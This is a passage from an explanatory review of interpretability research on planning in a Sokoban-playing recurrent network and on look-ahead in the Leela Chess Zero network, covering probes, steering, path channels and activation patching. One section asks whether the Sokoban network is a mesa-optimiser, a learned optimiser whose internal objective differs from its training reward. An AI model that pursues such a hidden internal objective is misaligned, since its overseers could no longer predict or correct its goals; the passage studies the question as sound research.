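To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues steered the agent with the probes' vectors in two sets of 200 levels. Each set had 25 handmade levels, each in eight rotated or reflected versions. In the first set, a short route and a long route led to the area with the boxes. In the second, the agent could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent always chose the short route.

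To change this, the researchers added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. They changed one layer at a time and counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

| Layer changed | Agent route: probe vectors | Agent route: random vectors | Box route: probe vectors | Box route: random vectors |
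|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did better on average than random vectors in every case. The gap was smallest for box routes in layer 1, and results varied widely between sets of random vectors. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the probe vectors seem to have worked by changing the plan.

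Bush and colleagues don't explain why box routes were harder to redirect. When they left out the "never" vectors in a follow-up, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. They infer that the network plans the two differently and that the agent's path depends more on which squares to avoid.

The difference may also come from the choice of levels. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single steps of the plan in ordinary hard levels and found the opposite ranking. Their edits had the intended effect 49.3% of the time for box directions but only 7.1% for agent directions. In Bush and colleagues' agent-route levels, the agent can walk either way without pushing anything. In ordinary play, the boxes' routes largely determine where the agent has to walk, so an edit to its path is less likely to succeed.

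### When the plans emerge in training

If the network uses these arrows to plan, it should start to benefit from thinking time at about the point in training when the arrows become readable. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. They trained new probes on each copy and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels the copy could solve with five thinking steps than without them. How well the probes read the arrows was strongly correlated with the number of extra levels solved. Copies whose decoded plans improved during the thinking steps also tended to solve more levels with those steps.

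Many abilities improve early in training, so this kind of correlation is only supporting evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that most of the benefit from thinking time appeared within 70 million steps. The benefit later levelled off on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that on medium levels the network had become better at taking extra time when it was needed, without being forced to.

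### Does this meet the definition of planning?

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them. The evidence that the network forms plans is strong. The probes recover connected routes, and Taufeeque and colleagues could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The steering experiments show that the plans influence behaviour, although the clearest results come from simple, handmade levels.

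The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of selected examples in which a bad route gives way to a better one. Bush and colleagues don't report how often this happens in ordinary play. A network could also have learned to correct common faults by pattern matching.

Bush and colleagues built 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. They added a vector at the corridor's entrance that marked it as a square the agent would step onto. When they did this in layer 2, the agent often moved the nearby box out of the way and solved the level, although the edit did not specify anything about the box. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan, either in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. The result is causal evidence that one part of the plan constrains another, which is close to what evaluation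 requires.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested for search, a stricter standard that requires the network to produce several plans, predict their outcomes and choose the one with the highest value. They saw one plan replace another but found no sign that the network held two at once and compared them. A probe for the value of each plan failed. The thinking time a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

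The network therefore plans by the looser definition, if detecting and repairing a faulty route counts as evaluating it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later strengthened this case by identifying weights that erase blocked routes backwards from the obstacle, and a mechanism by which stronger pieces of a route suppress weaker, conflicting ones. The network can therefore choose between competing routes, although how strongly its activations represent a route does not necessarily reflect a prediction of how well that route would turn out.

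## How do the Sokoban network's weights build a plan?

The arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded grow, turn and vanish from one tick to the next. Probes can show these changes, but finding their cause requires reading the weights that turn one tick's activations into the next. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this for their own copy of the network in *Interpreting learned search*, later published as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They chose this network because it has only about 1.29 million weights, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the researchers, hoped to reverse-engineer it completely and see what planning looks like when a network learns it, as he explained in an interview, AXRP's *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming* (2025).

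### The plan in 59 channels

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board, which gives a map with one activation per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by what a strong activation seemed to mark.

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
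| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Entity | 8 | A target, or sometimes a box or the agent |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, on the agent's square only |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, on every square |
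| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups contain 59 channels, which the researchers call path channels. The other 37 describe the present board, hold the next move or have no clear meaning. The table and the descriptions below leave out two complications. Some channels mark a planned move with a strongly negative activation instead of a positive one, and many store the move a square or two away from where it belongs.

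To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear formula. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.21 with the real activations when the formula used only the current board, and 0.66 when it could also use the agent's and boxes' future moves. For the entity channels, the correlation rose only from 0.71 to 0.77, as expected if these channels mainly describe the present.

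Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels cover the longer range. For both ranges, in more than 95% of comparisons, the channels activate more strongly at a square where a particular push will happen than at one where it won't.

The network needs both long-term and short-term channels when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second will later go down. A long-term channel, number 14 in the first layer, already holds "down" for that square and sends it toward a short-term "down" channel in the second layer. The short-term "right" channel blocks this signal by keeping a gate closed. (A gate is a set of activations that multiply other activations, and it is closed when they are near zero.) Once the first box has gone right, the "right" activation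 disappears, the gate opens and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

### How a path starts and grows

A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies around every square. The network's first kernels are in its encoder, which turns the picture of the board into activations. The encoder has no non-linear steps, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply its weights by those that follow it to get a single 9-by-9 kernel from the picture to each gate of a channel. In the kernels for pushing a box right, a box activates a few squares to its right and a target activates a few squares to its left. The network therefore starts with short pieces of path at both ends of a possible route.

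Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, connect the path channels to one another and lengthen these pieces. In a "right" channel, a forward kernel passes activation from each square to the square on its right, and a backward kernel passes it to the left. This is why Bush and colleagues saw lines of arrows growing from boxes and targets at the same time. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a path going right can continue downwards. Their weights are smaller than those of the forward and backward kernels, so paths tend to turn only where they can't go straight.

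The extension kernels encode the fact that pushing a box right in Sokoban moves it one square to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe them as a transition model, the part of a planner that computes the result of each action. A single kernel can carry activation only one square, but the network has similar channels in all three layers, so a path can grow by several squares in one step. On a 20-by-20 board, paths reached 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.

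This pattern is clearest when the researchers average the kernels over many channels. When they plotted the individual kernels that connect the "down" channels for boxes, many showed the expected pattern, but most did not. The average may describe the combined effect well, but it doesn't show what the irregular kernels contribute.

### How paths stop, retreat and compete

The encoder and the entity channels add negative activation at targets and obstacles such as walls, which stops the extension kernels from continuing a path straight through them. When a box or the agent arrives on a new square, the encoder's kernels also erase the completed move from the plan by adding activation of the opposite sign.

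Negative activation can also undo a path that leads nowhere. The extension kernels carry negative values as well as positive ones, so if the far end of a path becomes strongly negative, they pass the negative activation back square by square and weaken the path.

The last mechanism chooses between directions. On each square, each short-term channel for a box's movement tends to reduce the activations of the channels for the other directions. The strongest direction suppresses the others and increases its lead, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Long-term channels don't take part, so a plan for later can survive on a square where another move comes first.

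A small example with made-up activations shows how the parts work together. A box stands on A, the first of three floor squares, A, B and C, in a row from left to right. To the right of C is a wall. The box could also go down from A, along a longer route that does lead to a target. At the start, A has an activation of 1 in the "right" channel and 0.8 in the "down" channel. Four rules then give each tick's activations from those of the tick before:

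- In the "right" channel, each floor square adds its neighbours' activations to its own.
- No activation can go above 1 or below −3.
- When the path reaches the wall square, that square switches to −3 and stays there.
- The "down" activation on A is 0.8 minus the "right" activation on A, or 0 if the result is negative.

| Tick | A, right | B, right | C, right | Wall, right | A, down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
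| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| 8 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0.8 |

"Right" wins on A at tick 1, and the path extends to C by tick 2 and reaches the wall at tick 3. At tick 4, C receives 1 from itself, 1 from B and −3 from the wall, for a total of −1. The negative values then spread to B and A. The "right" activation on A has fallen to 0 at tick 7, so "down" returns to 0.8 at tick 8 and the other route can start to grow. The rules together remove the whole route, although no single rule refers to the route as a whole.

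Taufeeque and colleagues observed the same sequence in the real network on a 20-by-20 level. A path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction because the straight kernels are stronger. It turned at one wall and then ran into another, where a gate with strongly negative activations on wall squares made the path's activation negative. The negative values travelled back to the junction and weakened the straight route. A path then grew in the other direction and met the one coming from the box.

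When the researchers forced the activations near that second wall to be positive, the path stayed and the network tried to join the two ends through the wall. They repeated this test on 512 levels, at moments when a planned move had lost more than half its activation in one step and the activation at a neighbouring square had been negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that many losses in short-term channels come from competition between directions or from rules that keep boxes from getting stuck.

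One test of this competition used a level with two equally good routes, one right then down and the other down then right. The network normally settled on one within a few ticks. When the kernels between the "right" and "down" channels were set to zero, both routes stayed active. These suppressing weights had appeared by about 19 million of the two billion training steps.

The network must also turn its plan for the boxes into a move by the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, and the weights from one "box down" channel to an "agent down" channel copy the path one square higher. The agent-movement channels also build a path from the agent to the box. The next-action channels then pick out the move planned for the agent's square and spread it across the board, where the small final network can read it.

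### How well do the tests support this account?

If the path channels hold the plan, the network should solve fewer levels when those channels lose their memory. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the activations of a group of channels with those they would have had if the network had started with an empty memory one observation earlier. The group could still carry out short computations but lost all older information. They then measured how much the share of medium-difficulty levels solved fell compared with the normal network.

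| Channels that lost their older memory | Number | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

The middle row matches the number of channels, because removing more channels would be expected to do more harm. Even with the number matched, losing memory in path channels did about four times as much damage. The test shows where the network keeps information over time, but a channel can be important without doing that. For example, ablating one entity channel that marks targets and boxes changed the outcome on 18 of 20 levels.

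In a second test, they edited channels to make the agent take a different move and counted how often it took any of the alternatives. They did this for 10,000 moves and compared the results with those for the probes that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% ± 0.4 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% ± 1.9 |
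| Box-movement channels | 86.3% ± 2.1 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% ± 2.1 |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% ± 2.5 |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% ± 0.7 |

The next-action channels do best because they are closest to the output, so their scores say little about planning. The agent-movement channels do worse than the box-movement channels partly because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included moves where it was. (The probes score higher here than in the earlier single-step edits, probably because success with any alternative move now counts.)

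The channels' advantage over the probe is large for agent movements, but for box movements it is small enough that the margins of error overlap. The probes took their information from these same channels, so the difference must come from how they combined it. There are two likely reasons, though neither has been measured. Because a probe is trained to predict, it may give weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the move, like the misleading direction in the maze example. The probes also dealt with one square at a time, and since many channels store a move a square or two away, some of a probe's edit may have landed on the wrong square.

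The third test used the account to repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, the network solves some levels but fails on others that are no harder in principle, because activations fade as a path gets longer and paths die out after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2. Paths then stayed active for longer, and the network solved a 40-by-40 version of the level described above that it had previously failed. On a family of zigzag levels, the largest board it could solve grew from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

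Multiplying by 1.4 was too much for the 40-by-40 level, where the path got stuck in a loop and the other activations changed chaotically. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels also worked less well than scaling all the memory kernels. The repair therefore supports the diagnosis that fading activations were the problem, but it doesn't show that the path channels alone were responsible. The final part of the network works only on boards of the original size, so on larger ones the researchers replaced it with a small probe, whose output matched the original's on 77.9% of moves.

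### Do the activations work like values?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations act as a value function, which in a textbook planner estimates how good each option is. Positive activation spreads along a path when it is good, and negative activation when it is bad. The result determines which paths persist and which direction the network selects on a square. Any other part of the network can favour a route by adding activation to it.

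True values would depend on a route's length, however, because every step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward. The researchers tested this on a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter one. This suggests that path activations don't measure length. In ordinary play, the network usually finds short routes because all paths grow at about the same speed, so a short one connects first.

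A sceptic can say that this makes the activations a measure of priority, since they determine which path wins but don't predict how much reward it will bring. The network has a separate output that estimates the state's value, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably works by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network calculates the value from the plan, which would also fit the failure of the earlier probe for each plan's value.

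Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues have become more cautious about the comparison to a value function. Their original subtitle included the term, while the published title refers only to path channels and kernels. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they call it "sort of a value function", which seems about right. The activations rank competing paths, as values would, but the ranking depends on how a path grew as well as on where it leads.

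### Is the network a mesa-optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that itself searches for plans that score well on an internal objective. Their definition requires the network to represent that objective explicitly. In 2024, *Pacing Outside the Box* called the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser based on its behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues later went further and said that their work settles whether mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist.

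They support their case by identifying the parts of the network that build routes with a learned transition model, withdraw those that fail, and select among the rest by activation. The network's criterion for choosing a route also differs from the reward used in training. The case of the two half-built routes is a harmless counterpart to the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' example. In ordinary play, the route that connects first is nearly always the shortest, and only an artificial situation distinguishes the two rules.

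A reader of *Pacing Outside the Box* had suggested that extra time might only let the network recognise more complicated patterns. Studying the weights also resolves much of this doubt, because it shows that during the extra ticks the network lengthens routes, drops blocked ones and tries others.

The goal of getting boxes onto targets clearly shapes the process, since entity channels mark the targets and the encoder starts paths there. But Taufeeque and colleagues have found no place where the network scores a complete plan, so a sceptic can still ask where the objective is. In the AXRP interview, Garriga-Alonso said he had originally expected the network to predict several outcomes, give each one a number and pick the best. He had begun to suspect that this was the wrong picture of planning. The Sokoban network does pick the strongest number, but it does so separately on each square, and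 the numbers are for directions.

The label may also be too broad. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on the earlier work at FAR AI that led to the Sokoban study, describes a network that solves mazes by spreading a negative signal from every dead end until only the correct path remains. The post calls this network "technically a learned optimizer", but one whose range of goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network uses a quite similar method to withdraw blocked paths.

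Garriga-Alonso replies to this kind of comparison that Sokoban is a different sort of problem. A maze network can have an activation for every possible state, because a state is a position in the maze. On an open 8-by-8 board, one agent and four boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways. The network can't list them all, so it has to do something cleverer. This argument is fair for the game but weaker for the network, because Taufeeque and colleagues found in the weights that it has no unified representation of the state and processes each box separately. It mostly searches for routes across 64 squares, much as in a maze, with additional rules to handle conflicts between boxes. Those rules are among the parts that nobody has fully explained.

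The network is a mesa-optimiser if local competition between pieces of path counts as search, and if an objective can be spread over the weights that start, stop and select those pieces. Hubinger and colleagues more strictly require an explicitly represented objective, and the evidence does not show that the network has one.

### What the account leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues call their work a partial reverse-engineering. The largest gap is the 21 unlabelled channels. The researchers are confident that these affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, because those channels predict the next move almost perfectly. But accurate prediction doesn't rule out another route to the output. The unlabelled channels also seem to matter more on difficult levels. Adding future moves to the linear formula raised its correlation with their activations from 0.16 to 0.40, so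 they represent more than the current board.

Several behaviours also lack an explanation. The agent sometimes saves walking by pushing one box part of the way, turning to a second box and then returning to the first, but the account doesn't cover how or when it switches. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when a box and a target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

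The analysis also simplifies the network's memory. Each layer carries two sets of numbers from tick to tick, and the researchers concentrated on the one that seemed to matter more. When they replaced that set with its average at the start of every step, the network failed completely. Doing the same to the other set reduced performance by 21%, a much smaller effect but still too large to dismiss.

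Labelling these channels by hand took a long time, and the slides suggest the network as a test case for automating such work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) ran a related test. They gave teams of AI agents a trained box-pushing network and asked whether it plans, without giving them internet access or Bush and colleagues' results. Du and Chung had divided those results into 11 findings, and the teams rediscovered an average of 75.8% of them over three runs. The teams did best at decoding future moves with probes and less well at changing the network's behaviour or explaining how its plans form. They didn't discover that paths grow from both ends.

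## Do chess networks look ahead or recognise patterns?

The Sokoban network was small enough for Taufeeque and colleagues to trace much of its planning through its weights. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, plays a much harder game with a network about 85 times as large, and nobody has explained that network's weights in similar detail. Researchers have found that the network represents moves it might make later and that these representations affect its present choice. They disagree about whether this amounts to looking ahead.

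### A chess program without its search

Leela follows the method of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. A neural network guides a search algorithm through possible continuations. In training, the network's policy output learns to match how often the search visited each move, and its value output learns to predict a win, draw or loss.

The complete program looks ahead because people wrote its search algorithm to do so. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) therefore studied the network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network chooses a move in one pass through its layers, so any look-ahead must happen inside it. It still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that BT4, a newer version with 191 million weights, solves 93.5% of a standard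 set of 10,000 puzzles without search.

The Sokoban network learned from reward alone, but Leela's policy network learned from targets produced by a search program that looks ahead. Leela's network could have learned to reproduce those targets by recognising what good moves look like, or by doing some lookahead itself.

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers. It keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares, where a language model would keep one for each word. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and in each head 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers determine how much every square takes in from every other. The network scores a move using only the final vectors at the two squares involved. Leaving out a scaling factor, Monroe and colleagues compute the score as

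score(from → to) = q(from) · k(to)

where q and k are lists of numbers calculated from those two vectors. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved in them.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting each side's turn as one move. They discarded puzzles that a smaller Leela network could solve, because these might not require look-ahead. They also discarded puzzles that the main network got wrong, because they wouldn't know which continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. This selection favoured sacrifices, with the first two moves landing on the same square in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% originally.

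In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only move is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file, the column the king stands on. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. Without the rook move, White would simply have lost a knight. If the network looks ahead, the information it stores on h4 should therefore affect its choice of the knight move.

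To test this, the researchers patched in activations from a slightly altered puzzle, one square and one layer at a time. They chose alterations that strongly affected the main network's choice but hardly affected the smaller network's. In the knight puzzle, the alteration was on h6, between h4 and the king. Patching h6 had the largest effect in early layers, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 dominated in the late ones.

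The same pattern held on average. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88. (The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so this would turn 50% into 13%.) Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

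One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), seems to carry this information back to the present move. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention numbers brings information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, as from h4 to g6. Setting this number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 to zero together had a much smaller effect.

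Another 78 of the network's 360 heads attend between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. The researchers stopped the heads matching the piece played on the third move from carrying information out of its landing square. In the knight puzzle, this would remove information about what a rook on h4 attacks. The intervention lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with continuations longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

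Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It imitates the way an attention head compares squares, giving each square y the score

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first))

where h(y) is the vector at y, h(first) is the vector at the first move's landing square, and U and V are learned matrices. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

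Attempts to steer the network with the probe were inconclusive. In an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often harmed the network's play, but so did other changes to the activations. Bush and colleagues made a Sokoban network switch to a chosen move by adding a probe vector, but Jenner's team had no such result in chess. Jenner also said that on some puzzles, none of the interventions had any effect.

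### Could it be recognising longer patterns?

A reader commenting on Jenner's post of the same title (2024) argued that the network might have learned multi-move patterns instead of looking ahead. It might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With further training, it would learn exceptions. For example, the knight sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4.

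A network that recognises patterns would also need to represent whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would harm its play too. The reader concluded that the paper's methods cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both require the same information. A network that looks ahead would obtain it through a general procedure of predicting moves and assessing the resulting positions, while a pattern recogniser would have to learn the conditions for each kind of combination.

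Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between looking ahead and recognising patterns. A network could learn the g6 pattern for those exact squares, or for mirrored positions as well. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture anything on g6. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and argued that it uses the same attention heads to consider future moves in many different positions.

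The reader accepted that the network has general parts, such as those that work out which squares a piece can reach, but doubted that it could use them in a combination it had never seen. If no training game had shown a bishop blocking this mate, a network that looks ahead could still find the block by examining the position after the rook move, while a pattern recogniser would miss it. The piece-movement heads are therefore good evidence that the network has general parts, but weaker evidence that it can combine them to work out new lines of play.

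### What result would separate the two?

The reader proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate. The researchers would remove one tactical pattern from the training examples for checkmate prediction but keep it in those for move prediction. A network that looks ahead could still play through the moves internally and recognise the mate. Jenner expected the network to succeed with a narrow pattern but was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back row. The result would also depend on how much computation the two outputs shared. None of the later studies of Leela described below controls the training data in this way.

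*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) provides partial evidence from a different chess transformer, a network with 270 million weights tested on positions very unlike those it had trained on. The network consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, it adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs that search. The network can therefore recombine what it has learned, but choosing a legal move doesn't require look-ahead, and choosing a good one may not either.

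Performance on deeper puzzles doesn't show whether a network looks ahead or recognises patterns. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested BT4 on forced mates and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move preserved the mate. A "mate in five" means five moves by the winning side. After a correct first move, it becomes a mate in four, so dividing the mate-in-five solve rate by the mate-in-four rate gives a rough estimate of how often the network gets the first move right. This assumes that the positions reached are about as hard as those in the mate-in-four set.

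| Forced mate in | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75% |

As solutions get longer, the network has more chances to make a mistake, but its first move also gets worse. A network that could look only a few moves ahead would show this decline. So would a pattern recogniser, because there are many more possible long combinations than short ones, and its training would cover a smaller share of them.

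### Later moves and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network as Jenner and colleagues on longer puzzles, including 2,200 with seven moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, counting the one about to be played. Probes on the trained network still detected that move's landing square slightly better than probes on a random network, but their accuracy was low. Patching also showed effects from later moves.

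Cruz sorted puzzles by numbering the landing squares in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice is a "112" puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. L12H12 mattered most in these puzzles, and patching it reduced the log odds by 0.73. In "123" puzzles, where all three moves land on different squares, no head had a strong effect.

This dependence on puzzle type fits pattern recognition. But L12H12 also seemed to respond when the same capture pattern came later in a sequence, carrying information from the fifth move's square in some puzzles. Cruz took this as a sign of a mechanism that works at different distances into the future. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in longer lines that didn't end in checkmate. Cruz concedes that the results can't show whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern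 matching.

To see whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which it gave two moves a probability of about one half each. The two moves led to continuations on different squares. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. Information about later moves in both lines therefore affected the choice.

This doesn't show that the network compared the two outcomes, because its move probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening one move makes the other more likely even if the network assessed them separately. Attention head L12H12 carried information within each line, not between them. Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test that comes closer to showing a comparison. In a few positions with two ways to begin a mate, the value output stayed high when the researchers disrupted either one alone, but fell when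 they disrupted both. The value output seemed to depend on having at least one working mate. The researchers never tested this systematically.

### Solutions that the final layers reject

In some puzzles, the network seems to find the solution and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens to get a preferred move at every layer. This method leaves out the contributions of later layers and feeds an intermediate result to the policy output. Playing strength rose slowly to a rating of 1082 after layer 10, then climbed to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network.

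They found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. The puzzles passed Jenner and colleagues' filters, except the requirement that the network solve them. Given the correct first move, the network also had to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's remaining moves. Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Nearly half of the solutions led to checkmate.

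Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests. The third move's square was again unusually important, and in 61.6% of the puzzles, cutting the same connection in L12H12 did more damage than cutting all the other 4,095. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The mechanism therefore still operates when the network fails to solve a puzzle. But the meaning of these tests is disputed, so the results don't show that the mechanism is an algorithm for looking ahead.

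A preference for safety seems to override it. The researchers used formulas from an older version of the chess program Stockfish to measure how each layer's preferred moves affected features such as king safety and threats. Late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. Steering layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On 10,000 general puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new mistakes. Steering with random vectors had much less effect.

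Some of this improvement may have come from a general push towards aggressive moves, which often solve puzzles. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the steering did more than restore solutions the network had already found.

The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, the policy would have learned to play that move. They suggest that caution usually works in ordinary games and that the network also plays cautiously in positions where caution is wrong.

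Miłosz and colleagues found similar near misses in BT4, which ranked the correct move second in 71% of its failures. When they trained a version only on puzzles, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost about 258 rating points in games. Solving puzzles is therefore different from playing well, which matters for the look-ahead debate because most of the evidence comes from puzzles. Jenner wrote in the comments on the post that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions.

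### Replacing attention as well as the MLPs

Studies of single heads leave most of the network unexplained. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, therefore built sparse replacements for all the attention and MLP layers in BT4. They used transcoders for the MLPs and a method called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, for the attention layers. Each Lorsa feature computes a single number at square i,

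z(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) (w · x(j))

where x(j) is the vector at square j, w is a list of weights, and A(i, j) is how much i attends to j. The feature then adds its own direction to square i, multiplied by z(i). Because z(i) is a sum over squares, researchers can see how much each one contributed. Each replacement layer has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square.

Lin and colleagues trace a move by removing one feature at a time from the original network and recording how the move's probability and later features change. They call the most influential features and their connections a reasoning pathway.

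In the main example, White's queen can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7, where a bishop on d3 protects it. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7. Three Lorsa features carried information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking those connections lowered the probability of the mating move to 23.4%, and subtracting the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%.

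Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, which no rook defended, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. This is evidence that the network takes the opponent's possible reply into account.

A white pawn on g2 that had nothing to do with the mate made the network less likely to play the mating move. Removing the feature that marked this pawn raised the move's probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overvalues defence, which agrees with what Sandmann and colleagues found. The details of Lin and colleagues' explanation are less certain. Part of it relies on a feature for exchanging queens, but steering that feature directly raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points.

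They also compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves in many positions. They measured overlap as the number of features the two sets shared, divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined.

| Positions compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Random positions | 7.05% |
| One move clearly preferred | 1.63% |
| Two moves almost equally likely | 8.39% |
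| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% |

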